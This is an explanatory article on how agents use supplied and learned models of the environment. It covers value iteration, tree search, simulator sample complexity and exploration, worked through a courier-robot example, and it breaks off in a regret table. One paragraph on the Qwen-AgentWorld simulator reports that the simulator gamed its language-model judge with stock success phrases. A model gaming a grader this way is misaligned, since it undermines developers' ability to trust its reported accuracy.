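# External and internal models of the environment in agent decision making, and acting when neither can be trusted

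## What a model of the environment is and where it comes from

In artificial intelligence and control engineering, a model of the environment is anything that an agent can use to predict how the environment will respond to its actions. Examples include the rules of chess, a flight simulator, a bus timetable and a walker's rough idea of how long it takes to reach the station. A model lets an agent compare actions before taking any of them. An agent that has no model must try actions to find out what they do, or rely on habits formed by earlier trial and error.

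Some models are given to the agent, like the rules of chess, and others are learned from experience. Either kind can be wrong. Researchers have studied how to learn models and plan with them for decades, but they agree far less about what an agent should do when it has no good reason to trust any model it has. The vocabulary comes mainly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards and penalties, and from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other systems.

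### The decision problem

An agent is whatever makes the choices, and its environment is everything it deals with but cannot change at will. When a woman travels to work, she is the agent, and the streets, the buses, the weather and even her own tired legs are part of the environment. The boundary depends only on what she can control, so the buses are still part of the environment even if she knows the timetable by heart. An agent can also know exactly how its environment works and still not know how to act in it, just as anyone can see how a Rubik's cube turns but few people can solve one.

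A state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as "at the bus stop, 8.10, raining". An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as waiting or walking. A reward is a single number for how good the immediate result is, such as minus one for every minute of travel. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation, such as "walk if the next bus is more than ten minutes away". The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it follows a given policy, and the value of an action is defined in the same way. An action with a low immediate reward can still have a high value. Running for the bus, for example, is unpleasant but is still the better choice if it saves half an hour at the stop.

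The horizon is the number of future steps that a decision takes into account. It may be one trip when the woman decides whether to run, and a year of trips when she decides whether to buy a bicycle. Discounting makes later rewards count for less, much as most people would rather have ten pounds today than ten pounds next year. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 three steps away counts as 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. The discounted total, or return, is then

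J = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. With a finite horizon the sum stops after a fixed number of steps. With an infinite horizon, as Moerland (2021), in *The Intersection of Planning and Learning*, points out, the theory requires γ to be below 1 so that the sum stays finite. A reward of 6 at every step for ever adds up to 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 when γ is 0.9, and to infinity when γ is 1.

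A Markov decision process, or MDP, combines these pieces. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor, a probability for each starting state, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The agent's task is to find a policy with the highest expected return. The process is named after the Markov property, which requires the present state to contain everything about the past that affects the future. If the bus drivers have been on strike since Monday, the state "at the bus stop, 8.10, raining" lacks this property, because a bus is less likely to arrive than on a morning before the strike that fits the same description. The state must also include whether the drivers are on strike.

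Often the agent cannot see the whole state and has to work from partial observations. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) treats this as the general case for agents that must handle many environments. Even when such an agent can see the current physical state completely, its past observations help it work out which environment it is in.

### The courier robot

One small decision problem is enough to compare most of the methods in this field. A courier robot stands at a depot with a parcel. It can take the road, which earns a reward of 6 for certain, or a shorter route over an old bridge. The bridge crossing succeeds with probability p, and the robot earns 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

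The problem has two versions. In the recoverable version, a robot that fails a crossing loses one delivery and is back at the depot for the next job. In the irreversible version, the robot sinks to the bottom of the river and can't make any more deliveries.

| Action at the depot | Outcome | Probability | Reward | Next state, recoverable version | Next state, irreversible version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
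| Road | Parcel arrives | 1 | 6 | At the depot | At the depot |
| Bridge | Crossing succeeds | p | 10 | At the depot | At the depot |
| Bridge | Crossing fails | 1 − p | 0 | At the depot | Out of service |

"Out of service" is a terminal state, where the agent has no actions left. Moerland notes that a terminal state can equivalently be described as one where every action leads back to the same state and earns no reward.

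For a single delivery the two versions are the same problem, since there is no later delivery to lose. The road gives a reward of 6, and the bridge gives an expected reward of p × 10 + (1 − p) × 0 = 10p, so the bridge is better only if p exceeds 0.6. For example, the robot should cross at p = 0.7, where the bridge's expected reward is 7, but take the road at p = 0.5, where it is 5. At exactly 0.6 the two are equally good. Because the aim is to maximise expected return, the comparison treats a certain 6 and an average of 6 as equal. If a single day without income would ruin the robot's owner, the rewards should reflect that.

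The two versions give different totals over several deliveries. Suppose the robot plans to take the bridge five times and would fail only on the third. In the recoverable version it earns 10 + 10 + 0 + 10 + 10 = 40. In the irreversible version it earns 10 + 10 + 0 = 20, because the last two deliveries never happen. How much this should raise the p the robot requires depends on the horizon, and working that out takes planning.

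The number p describes chance in the bridge itself, and the robot may or may not know its value. Moerland illustrates the difference between chance and lack of knowledge with a scene from *Winnie-the-Pooh*, in which Pooh wonders whether a green or a blue balloon will better hide him from the bees while he goes after their honey. Pooh cannot be certain what the bees will do, because their behaviour varies. Christopher Robin expects them to notice Pooh under either balloon, probably because he has seen more bees, or different ones, and so has learned another model. More experience would reduce the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge but not the uncertainty that comes from chance, so a robot that knows p is exactly 0.7 still loses three parcels in ten on average.

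### Listing the outcomes or sampling them

A model is what the agent uses in place of the environment's transition function. Sutton and Barto's definition, which the lecture slides *Model-Based RL* reproduce, is deliberately broad and covers anything the agent can use to predict the environment's response. The slides distinguish several kinds of model output, which differ in how much information they give the agent.

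A distribution model lists every possible next state and reward with its probability. For the bridge, it would list "10 with probability 0.7" and "0 with probability 0.3". A sample model, such as a simulator, produces one outcome at a time, drawn according to those probabilities. For the bridge, it might return two successes and then a failure, and the agent has to estimate the probability of success from such outcomes. The estimate is only approximate, since a hundred simulated crossings at p = 0.7 will typically produce about 70 successes, give or take five. A distribution model can also be used to draw samples. Sample models are still more common because they are often much easier to obtain. A programmer can write a card game in an afternoon but might need weeks to tabulate the probability of every hand.

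The slides add the expectation model, which predicts the average next state. It is easy to learn with standard methods, but it loses information, and in general the agent cannot chain its predictions. In the irreversible version of the bridge at p = 0.7, the average next state has the robot seven-tenths at the depot and three-tenths in the river. The robot can never be in that state, so a second prediction that starts from it may be meaningless.

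Most models in this literature are forward models, which predict what follows from a state and an action. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, list two other kinds. A backward model goes from a state to the states and actions that could have led to it, and an inverse model goes from a pair of states to the action that connects them. Zhu separates prediction conditioned on an action from passive prediction, such as forecasting the next frames of a video. Passive prediction is less helpful to an agent because it doesn't show how the agent's own choices change what happens. A film of other people's robots crossing bridges may contain a lot of information about p, but the courier still has to use it to predict what will happen if it crosses here.

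### Whether the agent can try again

Moerland also distinguishes between reversible and irreversible access to an environment's dynamics. With reversible access, the agent can retry any state, in any order, as often as it likes, while with irreversible access it has to continue from wherever its last action left it. A chess player analysing a position has reversible access because she can move a knight in her head and then put it back. Once she has moved the knight on the board and pressed the clock, she can't take the move back. Moerland's main case of irreversible access is the real world.

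Moerland defines a model as reversible access to the environment's dynamics, whether the agent was given the model or learned it. This definition is narrower than Sutton and Barto's in one respect, because it excludes a policy that merely reflects how the world works and that nobody can query about an arbitrary state and action. It also means that a video game can serve as a perfect model of itself if the player can save and reload at any point.

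Crossing the two distinctions gives four combinations. Reversible access to the full list of probabilities is the richest, because an agent that has it can always choose to look only at samples, or never to go back. A simulator provides reversible access to samples. In ordinary life, we have irreversible access to samples. In the remaining combination, the agent would see all the probabilities at each step but could continue only from the outcome that occurred. This is conceivable, but Moerland is not aware of a practical example.

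The word "irreversible" can describe either an agent's access to the environment, which is Moerland's sense, or the environment's transition function. The courier robot has irreversible access to the real bridge in both versions of the problem, because after losing a parcel it cannot return to the moment before the crossing and choose the road. The first version is still recoverable because its transition function brings the robot back to the depot, so it can try the bridge again on the next job. In the second version, no action leads back from the river. A simulator gives reversible access even to the second version, since the robot can fall off the simulated bridge a thousand times and begin each run at the depot.

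In the irreversible version, a robot still in service has never had a crossing fail, whatever the value of p. If it relies only on its own crossings, it has no evidence of failure. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as other robots, an inspector or a simulator. Zhu notes that exploratory actions can damage physical machines in general, and that many real situations cannot be reset to the same starting conditions.

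### Who supplied the model, and whether anyone can point to it

People often confuse a model's origin, meaning who supplied it, with its form, meaning whether it exists as a separate thing that one can query.

By origin, an external model is one that the agent receives from outside, such as rules, equations or a simulator. An internal model is one that the agent, or its training, forms from experience or data. By form, an explicit model is a distinct component: give it a state and an action, and it returns a prediction. An implicit model is knowledge of the environment's dynamics that an observer could recover from the agent's behaviour or workings, although nobody built a separate model in. (Whether agents without an explicit model really do contain such knowledge is a contested question with its own literature.)

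Whether a model is external or internal is easy to confuse with whether it is explicit or implicit, because the most familiar external models are explicit, like the rules of chess, and the most familiar internal ones are implicit, like a cyclist's sense of balance. Models can also be external and implicit, or internal and explicit.

| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| **External** | The rules of chess in a game program; a bridge inspector's figure for p | A controller whose settings an engineer computed from equations that the controller does not contain |
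| **Internal** | The robot's own tally of successful and failed crossings | A trained policy that avoids the bridge after rain, with no stored estimate of p |

The linear quadratic regulator, a standard design in control theory that Zhu describes, is an example of the top right-hand cell. An engineer starts from equations for how a machine moves and a penalty on error and effort, and computes a gain K, a set of numbers that turns the machine's current deviation s into a correction a = −Ks. The finished controller needs only K. The information about the machine in K came from outside the controller, but the controller contains no equations of motion that anyone could query, and it is far from obvious how much of them one could reconstruct from K alone.

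Moerland and colleagues keep the two questions separate. They use "known or learned" to describe a model's origin, and reserve another category, implicit model-based reinforcement learning, for methods that fold model learning, planning, or both into one larger optimisation. Origin matters in practice because a method with a learned model typically has to allow for the model's uncertainty, while a method with a known model can ignore it and concentrate on how good the final policy gets. This is sound for chess, where the supplied rules are the game, but a model can come from outside and still be wrong. An inspector's report that puts p at 0.95 is external, but if it is ten years old, the robot would be unwise to treat it as known.

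In control theory and neuroscience, the word "internal" refers to a model's location rather than its origin. In control theory, an internal model is usually one inside the controller, and since an engineer has often written it, it may well be external by origin. Neuroscientists use the phrase for the brain's means of predicting the body and its surroundings, whether learned or inherited. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the physical world in their minds.

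Research on search in language models uses "external" and "internal" in yet another way. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) calls a search external when a separate program explores sequences of moves and queries the language model at each step. It calls a search internal when the language model writes out the whole search as text in a single call. These terms describe where the search runs, not who supplied the model of the environment. The paper's external search can run without a game engine by using a model that is internal by origin, because the team trained a language model of 2.7 billion parameters on text about four board games until it could predict the next position itself.

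The swap also shows how a model's origin can matter in practice. A learned predictor may return an illegal position, which a correctly written chess engine never does. Schultz and colleagues report few such errors. Their program discards any output it cannot parse, but a well-formed description of the wrong position would still pass.

The term "world model" is even looser. Zhu finds it applied to predictive dynamics models, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions jointly, and the Shanghai team sees no consensus on its definition. Zhu's own definition covers only learned representations, so it would exclude the rules of chess.

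### Three hard cases

A rulebook loaded into an agent's memory is an explicit external model. A programmer might copy the rules of chess into a program, or an inspector's figure for p into the courier robot. The information is now stored in the agent, but it still came from outside. The model becomes mixed once the agent starts to revise what it received. Suppose the inspector's figure is 0.8 and the robot gives it the weight of 50 crossings, which amounts to 40 successes. The robot then makes 50 recoverable crossings of its own, of which 30 succeed. Its new estimate is (40 + 30) / 100 = 0.7, half external and half internal by weight.

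Suppose a firm trains a traffic simulator on years of recordings and sells access to it. The simulator is a learned model, but it is external to a buyer's agent because neither that agent nor its training formed it. If the firm trains its own agent together with the simulator, the same network is internal to that agent. Whether a model is internal or external therefore depends on which agent is using it, and cannot be determined from the model alone. The buyer may be in the harder position, because its agent faces all the uncertainty of a learned model and may have no access to the recordings that would show where the data were sparse.

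*A pretrained language model.* The classification depends on which system is the agent. When the language model itself chooses the actions, whatever it has learned about their consequences is internal, because training formed that knowledge from data instead of the agent receiving a finished model. This holds even though people wrote the text, since all data come from outside the agent in that sense, including the robot's own record of crossings. The knowledge is also implicit, because the training objective was to predict the next word and nobody built in a separate model of the environment. According to Zhu, such knowledge could arise because internet-scale text contains many descriptions of events, actions and results, so training to predict the text partly rewards predicting the consequences.

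If the courier robot's planning program instead queries a language model about what is likely to happen on the bridge, the robot is the agent and the language model is an external source of predictions. A single system can also have both an external and an internal model. When a language model controls the courier and has the inspector's report in its instructions, the report is an external model, and the language model's weights may also contain an internal one. The two may give different values for p.

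## Acting on a model supplied with the problem

Suppose the courier robot's owner correctly tells it the value of p. The robot then knows all there is to know about the bridge, but it still has to decide whether to cross. Deciding this from a model, without acting in the real environment, is called planning. For a single delivery, the robot only has to compare p with the threshold of 0.6. Over several deliveries in the irreversible version, it also has to calculate how much later income it would lose if a crossing failed.

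### The Bellman equation and value iteration

The usual tool is an equation that the mathematician Richard Bellman published in the 1950s:

V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

Here V*(s) is the highest expected return the agent can get from state s, r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for action a, and the sum runs over every possible next state s′. The agent should take the action with the largest total of immediate reward and discounted future value. If it knows the values of the next states, it needs to look only one step ahead. But V* appears on both sides of the equation, so the equation doesn't directly give those values.

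Value iteration gets around this by starting from a guess, usually zero for every state. It puts the guess into the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) shows that each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge on the true values from any starting point.

Take the irreversible bridge with p = 0.9 and γ = 0.9. A sunk robot earns nothing more, so its value is 0. If V is the value of being back at the depot after this delivery, the two actions are worth

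road: 6 + 0.9V

bridge: 0.9 × (10 + 0.9V) = 9 + 0.81V

When the guesses start at zero, the nth pass also gives the best expected total for a robot with exactly n deliveries left.

| Deliveries left | Road first | Bridge first | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 9.00 | Bridge |
| 2 | 14.10 | 16.29 | Bridge |
| 3 | 20.66 | 22.19 | Bridge |
| 4 | 25.98 | 26.98 | Bridge |
| 5 | 30.28 | 30.85 | Bridge |
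| 6 | 33.77 | 33.99 | Bridge |
| 7 | 36.59 | 36.53 | Road |
| 8 | 38.93 | 38.64 | Road |

The bridge earns 3 more than the road on the present delivery, but it carries a one-in-ten risk of losing a future worth 0.9V, an expected loss of 0.09V. That loss exceeds 3 when V is above 33.3. A robot with seven deliveries left has six after this one, worth 33.99, so it should take the road. A robot with ten deliveries left should take the road four times and then the bridge for the last six, when it has less future reward to lose.

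If the deliveries never run out, the robot never gets down to its last six and should always take the road, which is worth 60. Always taking the bridge is worth 47.4, the solution of V = 9 + 0.81V. Value iteration finds the right action here long before it finds the right value. It selects the road from the seventh pass, when its estimate is still only 36.6, and needs 37 passes to come within 1 of the true 60. The number of passes depends on γ and the precision wanted, not on the number of states, but each pass covers every state and so takes longer in a larger problem.

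Policy iteration, the other classical method, alternates between computing the value of a whole policy and improving that policy. Suppose it starts from "always take the bridge", which is worth 47.4. Taking the road once and the bridge from then on would be worth 6 + 0.9 × 47.4 = 48.6, so the method switches to the road. Always taking the road is worth 60, and taking the bridge once before returning to the road would be worth only 57.6, so the method stops.

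### How much depends on p

If p is 0.95 instead of 0.9, always taking the bridge is worth 9.5 / (1 − 0.855) = 65.5, which beats the road's 60. The two are equal at p = 0.9375. For a single delivery, the bridge is better when p is above 0.6, and with two deliveries left, when p is above about 0.76. In the recoverable version, the threshold stays at 0.6 however many deliveries remain, because the robot ends up at the depot whatever happens.

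Suppose the robot trusts the inspector's old figure of 0.95 when the true one is 0.9. It plans correctly on the model it has and expects 65.5, but gets 47.4 on average. The road would have brought 60, so an error of 0.05 in one number has reduced its income by about a fifth. On a single delivery, the same error would have lost it nothing, since 0.9 and 0.95 are both well above 0.6.

### Planning a limited distance ahead

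Value iteration works through every state, which is practical for a robot with two states but not for chess. An agent can instead plan only from its current state, as far ahead as time allows, then take one action and plan again. Control engineers call this model predictive control, and Zhu contrasts it with dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes value iteration. Moerland and colleagues call the result a local solution, because it covers only some of the states and the agent can discard it after acting. A policy or table of values for every state is a global solution.

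A short lookahead can go wrong even on a perfect model. Suppose the courier faces unlimited deliveries at p = 0.9 but always plans only six ahead. It calculates that the bridge is worth 33.99 and the road 33.77, so it crosses the bridge. Each time it returns to the depot, it makes the same calculation and crosses again, until it sinks. It earns 47.4 on average instead of 60, although all its calculations are correct. If it planned seven deliveries ahead, it would stay on the road.

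It can also fix this by adding an estimate of the value of the rest of the future at the end of the lookahead. Any estimate above 33.3 for a robot at the depot leads it to choose the road, even if it plans only one delivery at a time. The correct value is 60, so a very inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision.

### Monte Carlo tree search and AlphaZero

Monte Carlo tree search combines a limited lookahead with estimates of this sort, and spends most of its effort on the moves that look best so far. It needs only a sample model. The program builds a tree with the current position at the root and possible moves as branches, and it repeats four steps many times:

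1. Starting at the root, it follows one branch after another until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. It chooses each branch by a score that favours moves with good results so far and moves it has seldom tried.
2. It adds the new position to the tree.
3. It estimates how good that position is. Early programs did this by playing random moves to the end of the game and noting who won.
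4. It goes back along the path to the root. For each move on the way, it adds one to the number of visits and includes the new estimate in the move's average result.

When time runs out, the program typically plays the most-visited move at the root. In a two-player game, it reverses the sign of the estimate at alternate levels because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other.

The best-known program of this kind to plan on exact rules is AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Its score for move a in position s has the form

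Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is a neural network's prior probability for the move, N(s) and N(s, a) count the visits to the position and the move, and c sets how much the program explores. For example, suppose c is 1 and the program has visited a position 64 times. It has tried move A 60 times with an average result of 0.3, and move B 4 times with an average of 0.2. The priors are 0.5 and 0.4. Then A scores 0.3 + 0.5 × 8/61 = 0.37 and B scores 0.2 + 0.4 × 8/5 = 0.84, so the next visit goes to B, although A has done better so far.

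AlphaZero evaluates positions with a network instead of playing random games to the end. The network takes a position and returns the prior probabilities along with v, the expected result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the probabilities control the breadth of the tree and v controls its depth. The search rarely tries moves with low probabilities, and it can stop at a position and use v without playing on. In the courier's problem, the estimate at the end of the lookahead served the same purpose as v.

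The network started with random parameters. AlphaZero played against itself, using the search to choose its moves. Training then brought the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices and v closer to the actual results, and the improved network guided the next games. In the DeepMind paper, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after 4 hours of training, and Elmo, a leading program for the Japanese game shogi, after less than 2. It overtook AlphaGo Lee, an earlier DeepMind Go program, after 8 hours.

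The hours make this sound cheap, but AlphaZero needed an enormous number of games. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) counts about 20 million in the first 4 hours and 44 million over 9. (It puts the victory over Stockfish at 9 hours, but the DeepMind paper is the better authority on that.)

The rules of chess are an exact model of the board, but they don't specify how the opponent will play. AlphaZero used its own policy to predict the opponent's moves, so it relied on an internal model even in this textbook case of planning with a supplied one. *Reinforcement Learning* warns that training against the current version of oneself can lead to overfitting, which here means getting good at beating one particular style of play. A later program, MuZero, searched with a learned model instead of the rules.

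### What a supplied model saves and what it costs

An agent with an accurate model does not need to explore (take actions just to find out what they do). AlphaZero could examine a queen sacrifice in its search and reject it without playing it. If p = 0.9, a courier that learned about the bridge only by crossing it would sink, on average, on its tenth crossing.

Other people can also check a plan that rests on a supplied model. Anyone with the same p can redo the sums above and confirm that the road is worth 60 and the bridge 47.4, whereas a policy learned by trial and error has no such calculation to check. But this only checks the step from the model to the plan, so if p is wrong, the checker will confirm the wrong plan.

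Acting on a supplied model takes computation and makes the agent depend on whoever wrote the model. If a programmer gets the castling rule wrong in a model of chess, a program that learns by self-play in that model will become very good at a slightly different game. More self-play will not reveal the mistake, because every game follows the same faulty rules, so someone has to compare the program's rules with those of real chess.

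### How many simulator queries are enough

An agent with a simulator can choose any state and action and query the simulator for one random outcome at a time. Theorists have worked out how many such queries the agent needs to find a good policy for a problem with S states and A actions.

Suppose the agent wants a policy whose value is within ε of the best from every state, and accepts a small probability δ of missing that target. With rewards between 0 and 1, Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the total number of queries as being of the order of

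S A / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

multiplied by a logarithm that includes δ. The method is simple. The agent queries every pair of state and action equally often, uses the observed frequencies as its transition function, and plans as if they were exact. (The proof also adds a tiny random amount to each reward, which needs no further queries.) No algorithm can do much better in general, because for any S, A and γ there is a decision problem on which every algorithm needs about this many.

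SA is the number of state-action pairs. The agent has to sample all of them, because in this setting what happens in one pair gives no information about the others. The factor 1/ε² means that halving the error takes four times as many samples, as in an opinion poll. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), indicates how many steps ahead rewards still matter much. It is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99, and because the formula cubes it, this tenfold increase multiplies the number of queries by 1,000. Higher confidence requires comparatively few extra queries, because δ appears only inside the logarithm.

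Chen and colleagues explain why the power is three and not four, using the simpler task of estimating the value of a fixed policy with N samples per state. The sampling error at one step depends on how widely the values of the possible next states vary, which can be as much as 1/(1 − γ), and these errors add up over about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Multiplying the two gives a total error of order 1/((1 − γ)²√N), so the N needed for a given error would grow as the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ). But the values can't vary that widely at every step, because the whole return is at most 1/(1 − γ). Accounting for this removes one factor of 1/(1 − γ) from N.

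Dividing the courier's rewards by ten puts them on the 0-to-1 scale. At p = 0.9, always taking the bridge is then 1.26 worse than always taking the road. Setting ε to 1.26 gives 1,000 / 1.26² ≈ 630 queries for each state-action pair, before the constant and the logarithm. A direct calculation gives a similar figure, since after 256 simulated crossings the standard error of the estimate of p is about 0.019, which puts the true value of 0.9 two standard errors below the switching point of 0.9375.

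The formula dates from *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Azar and Munos, 2012), which gave the first matching upper and lower bounds. For years the guarantees applied only to agents with at least SA/(1 − γ)² samples. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lowered this minimum to about SA/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the minimum fell from 10,000 samples per state-action pair to about 100.

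Building a model from the samples also compares well with learning values directly from them. Q-learning, a standard model-free method, updates its action values after each sample. According to Chi and colleagues, its plain form needs 1/(1 − γ) times as many queries in the worst case, or roughly ten times as many at γ = 0.9, although a refined version closes the gap. An agent can also estimate values well from a model that is still poor in most of its details. Chen and colleagues point out that the transition function for a fixed policy contains about S² numbers, while the number of samples needed to estimate the policy's value grows only in proportion to S.

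### When the simulator is only approximately right

All these bounds assume that the simulator draws outcomes from the true probabilities. If the real bridge holds 90 times in 100 but the simulated one holds 95 times, a million simulated crossings will give the robot an estimate very close to 95%, which is five percentage points too high.

Physics simulators, which engineers use to train robots and self-driving cars, are always approximate. Zhu finds that accuracy is hardest to achieve in scenes with many different objects, with surfaces in contact, or with people. Behaviour learned in simulation may then fail in the real world, a problem roboticists call the sim-to-real gap. Zhu names two causes. The simulator may get the dynamics wrong, for example by treating the bridge's planks as rigid when they bend. The robot may also meet situations that were rare or absent in training, such as ice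 on the planks.

The gap is easier to measure in software, where one can run the same command in the simulator and the real system and compare the results.

### Learned simulators for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by typing commands, calling tools, searching the web or clicking on a screen. Developers usually train such agents in real software, but some tasks involve irreversible operations or private systems, and real software seldom produces the failures an agent would learn most from. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, therefore trained a language model to simulate the software. It receives a description of the starting state, the session history and the agent's latest action, and writes what the software would return. In the terms used earlier, it is a sample model, and it is external to the agents that train in it.

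Qwen-AgentWorld simulates seven kinds of environment, representing screens as text: tool servers, web search, the command line, software engineering, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. The team trained it on more than 10 million recorded sessions, first to predict the software's responses, then to reason before predicting, and finally to score higher on accuracy through reinforcement learning. Another language model gave most of the accuracy score, and the simulator learned to raise it with phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The team countered this partly by adding automatic checks that such phrases could not influence.

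The team built AgentWorldBench from 2,170 moments in real sessions to measure fidelity. For each moment, the simulator predicts the software's next response, and a language model judges the prediction against the real response on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The average of these marks becomes a score out of 100. Calculated results have to match exactly, but timestamps only have to look plausible.

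The larger version of Qwen-AgentWorld scored 58.7, against 54.7 for the same base model without the special training and 58.3 for GPT-5.4, the best of the other models tested. Its lead over GPT-5.4 is too small to mean much. Three different judges gave different absolute scores but ranked the models almost identically, so the ranking is more reliable than the figure of 58.7. Every model did worst on web search, where the best score was 37.8. A simulator can hardly predict what a live search would return from only its training and a short description.

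The benchmark also starts each prediction from a true history. When an agent trains in the simulator, the simulator continues from its own earlier responses, for up to 50 turns in one of the team's experiments. A wrong file listing on the third turn can then make every later response wrong, and the benchmark score does not measure such compounding errors.

The team also trained agents in the simulator and evaluated them on tests they had not trained on. The table shows the results for agents built on a 35-billion-parameter model.

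| Test | Training in the simulator | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Decathlon (tasks across 32 applications) | Without control instructions | 32.4 | 31.5 |
| Tool Decathlon | With control instructions | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| MCPMark (multi-step tool use) | Without control instructions | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| MCPMark | With control instructions | 21.5 | 33.8 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts from the web) | Invented worlds | 34.0 | 50.3 |
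| Claw-Eval (everyday digital work) | 4,000 simulated environments | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| QwenClawBench (everyday digital work) | 4,000 simulated environments | 47.9 | 55.0 |

The first row gives a measured example of the gap between simulator and reality. After training in simulation, the agent scored 0.9 points lower in real software than it had before. That drop is too small to show that the training did harm, but the training clearly didn't help. The team attributes this to the simulator having too little information about the software's hidden state to respond as the real software would.

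The control instructions specified how the simulator should respond at each turn, including when to return errors or hold back part of an answer, and the final state that a successful agent should reach. They therefore made the practice harder and gave the simulator more information, and the results don't show how much each contributed. The quality of the simulator also mattered. When Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose model, simulated the everyday digital work, the agent's score rose by only 1.3 points on Claw-Eval and not at all on QwenClawBench.

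For web search, the team had the simulator invent self-consistent worlds instead of copying the real one. One such world had a smartphone market in 2029. This kept agents from answering from memory or picking up false facts about the real world. After this training, an agent scored 50.3 on WideSearch, compared with 45.6 for one trained on a live search engine. The comparison covers only the first 60 training steps. The team also instructed the simulator to leave full answers out of its search summaries, and its agent learned to open more pages, while the agent with the live engine learned to open fewer. The result suggests that well-designed practice helps, but it isn't evidence that the simulator resembled the web. All these figures come from the developer.

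In a further experiment, the team removed the separate simulator. They trained a model to predict the software's responses and then used that same model as the agent, which makes the knowledge internal. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 33.3 to 39.6, and the share of the agent's explicit predictions that came true rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. The team attributes the higher scores to the better predictions. That may be right, but they did not compare the agent with one given the same amount of other training, so extra practice in reasoning could explain part of the gain.

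## Building a model from experience

Often nobody can tell the courier robot the value of p, and nobody has built a simulator of the bridge. The robot can still cross the bridge, record what happens and build a model from the record. It no longer depends on someone else's figures, but it has to risk real parcels to get the information and decide how many the information is worth.

### Counting outcomes

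The simplest learned model is a table of counts. Moerland and colleagues give the estimate as

T̂(s′ | s, a) = n(s, a, s′) / n(s, a)

where n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, n(s, a, s′) is the number of those times that led to state s′, and the hat on T marks an estimate. The agent can estimate rewards in the same way. On the recoverable bridge it has to, because the robot returns to the depot after a success and a failure alike, and only the reward differs. If seven crossings out of ten succeed, its estimate of p is 0.7.

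The agent then plans as if the estimate were correct, which control theorists call certainty equivalence. Value iteration and the other methods for supplied models also work, because the calculation does not depend on where the probabilities came from.

Suppose the true p is 0.5, so that the road's 6 beats the bridge's average of 5. The robot makes ten trial crossings of the recoverable bridge and then settles on one route for good. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of successes and failures, 120 contain exactly seven successes, 45 contain eight, 10 contain nine and 1 contains ten, so the probability of seven or more is 176/1,024, or about 0.17. In all these cases the robot's estimate of p is at least 0.7, above the threshold of 0.6, so it wrongly settles on the bridge, where it expects at least 7 per delivery but earns 5 on average.

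More trials make this mistake rarer. With 100 trial crossings, the probability of more than 60 successes is under 2%. But each trial crossing earns 1 less on average than the road, so 100 trials earn about 100 less in total, while ten trials earn about 10 less.

A table of counts also stops working in large problems, because its size grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a state. A screen of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours can show 16⁴⁰⁹⁶ different pictures, and an agent will hardly ever see the same one often enough to count what follows. Most current systems therefore train a neural network to predict the next state, which lets them use experience in one state to make predictions in similar ones. However, a network will also make predictions for states unlike any in its data, and a plain network doesn't indicate how little evidence supports them. Moerland and colleagues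 note that Gaussian processes, an older statistical method, estimate their own uncertainty well but require more computation as the amount of data grows.

### Why a learner has to explore

A robot that keeps counting after its ten trials will usually discover that it has overrated the bridge. If it starts from seven successes in ten and five of its next ten crossings succeed, its estimate falls to 12/20 = 0.6, and after one more failure it will take the road instead.

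The opposite mistake, underestimating the bridge, doesn't correct itself. If the true p is 0.7, the bridge is the better route, but there is a 15% chance that five or fewer of the ten trials succeed. In that case the robot takes the road and learns nothing about the bridge from doing so, so its estimate never changes and it loses 1 on every later delivery. An agent that always takes the best action according to its model will keep testing actions it overrates but stop testing those it underrates.

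One remedy is to overrate actions on purpose until there is enough evidence about them. The robot can add a bonus to its estimate p̂ and compare the threshold of 0.6 with

p̂ + √(ln t / n)

where t is the number of deliveries so far, n is the number of crossings among them, and ln is the natural logarithm. After five successes in ten crossings, the bonus at the eleventh delivery is √(2.40 / 10) = 0.49. The total is 0.99, and the robot crosses again. The bonus shrinks as crossings accumulate, and it grows very slowly while the robot stays on the road, so the robot never gives up on the bridge altogether.

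The usual measure of the loss from exploration is regret, which is how much less reward an agent earns than a reference policy would. Here the reference is the best policy for the true p. The table gives the approximate average regret when p is 0.5.

| Deliveries | Ten trials, then a fixed choice | 100 trials, then a fixed choice | Optimistic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 180 | 116 | 690 |
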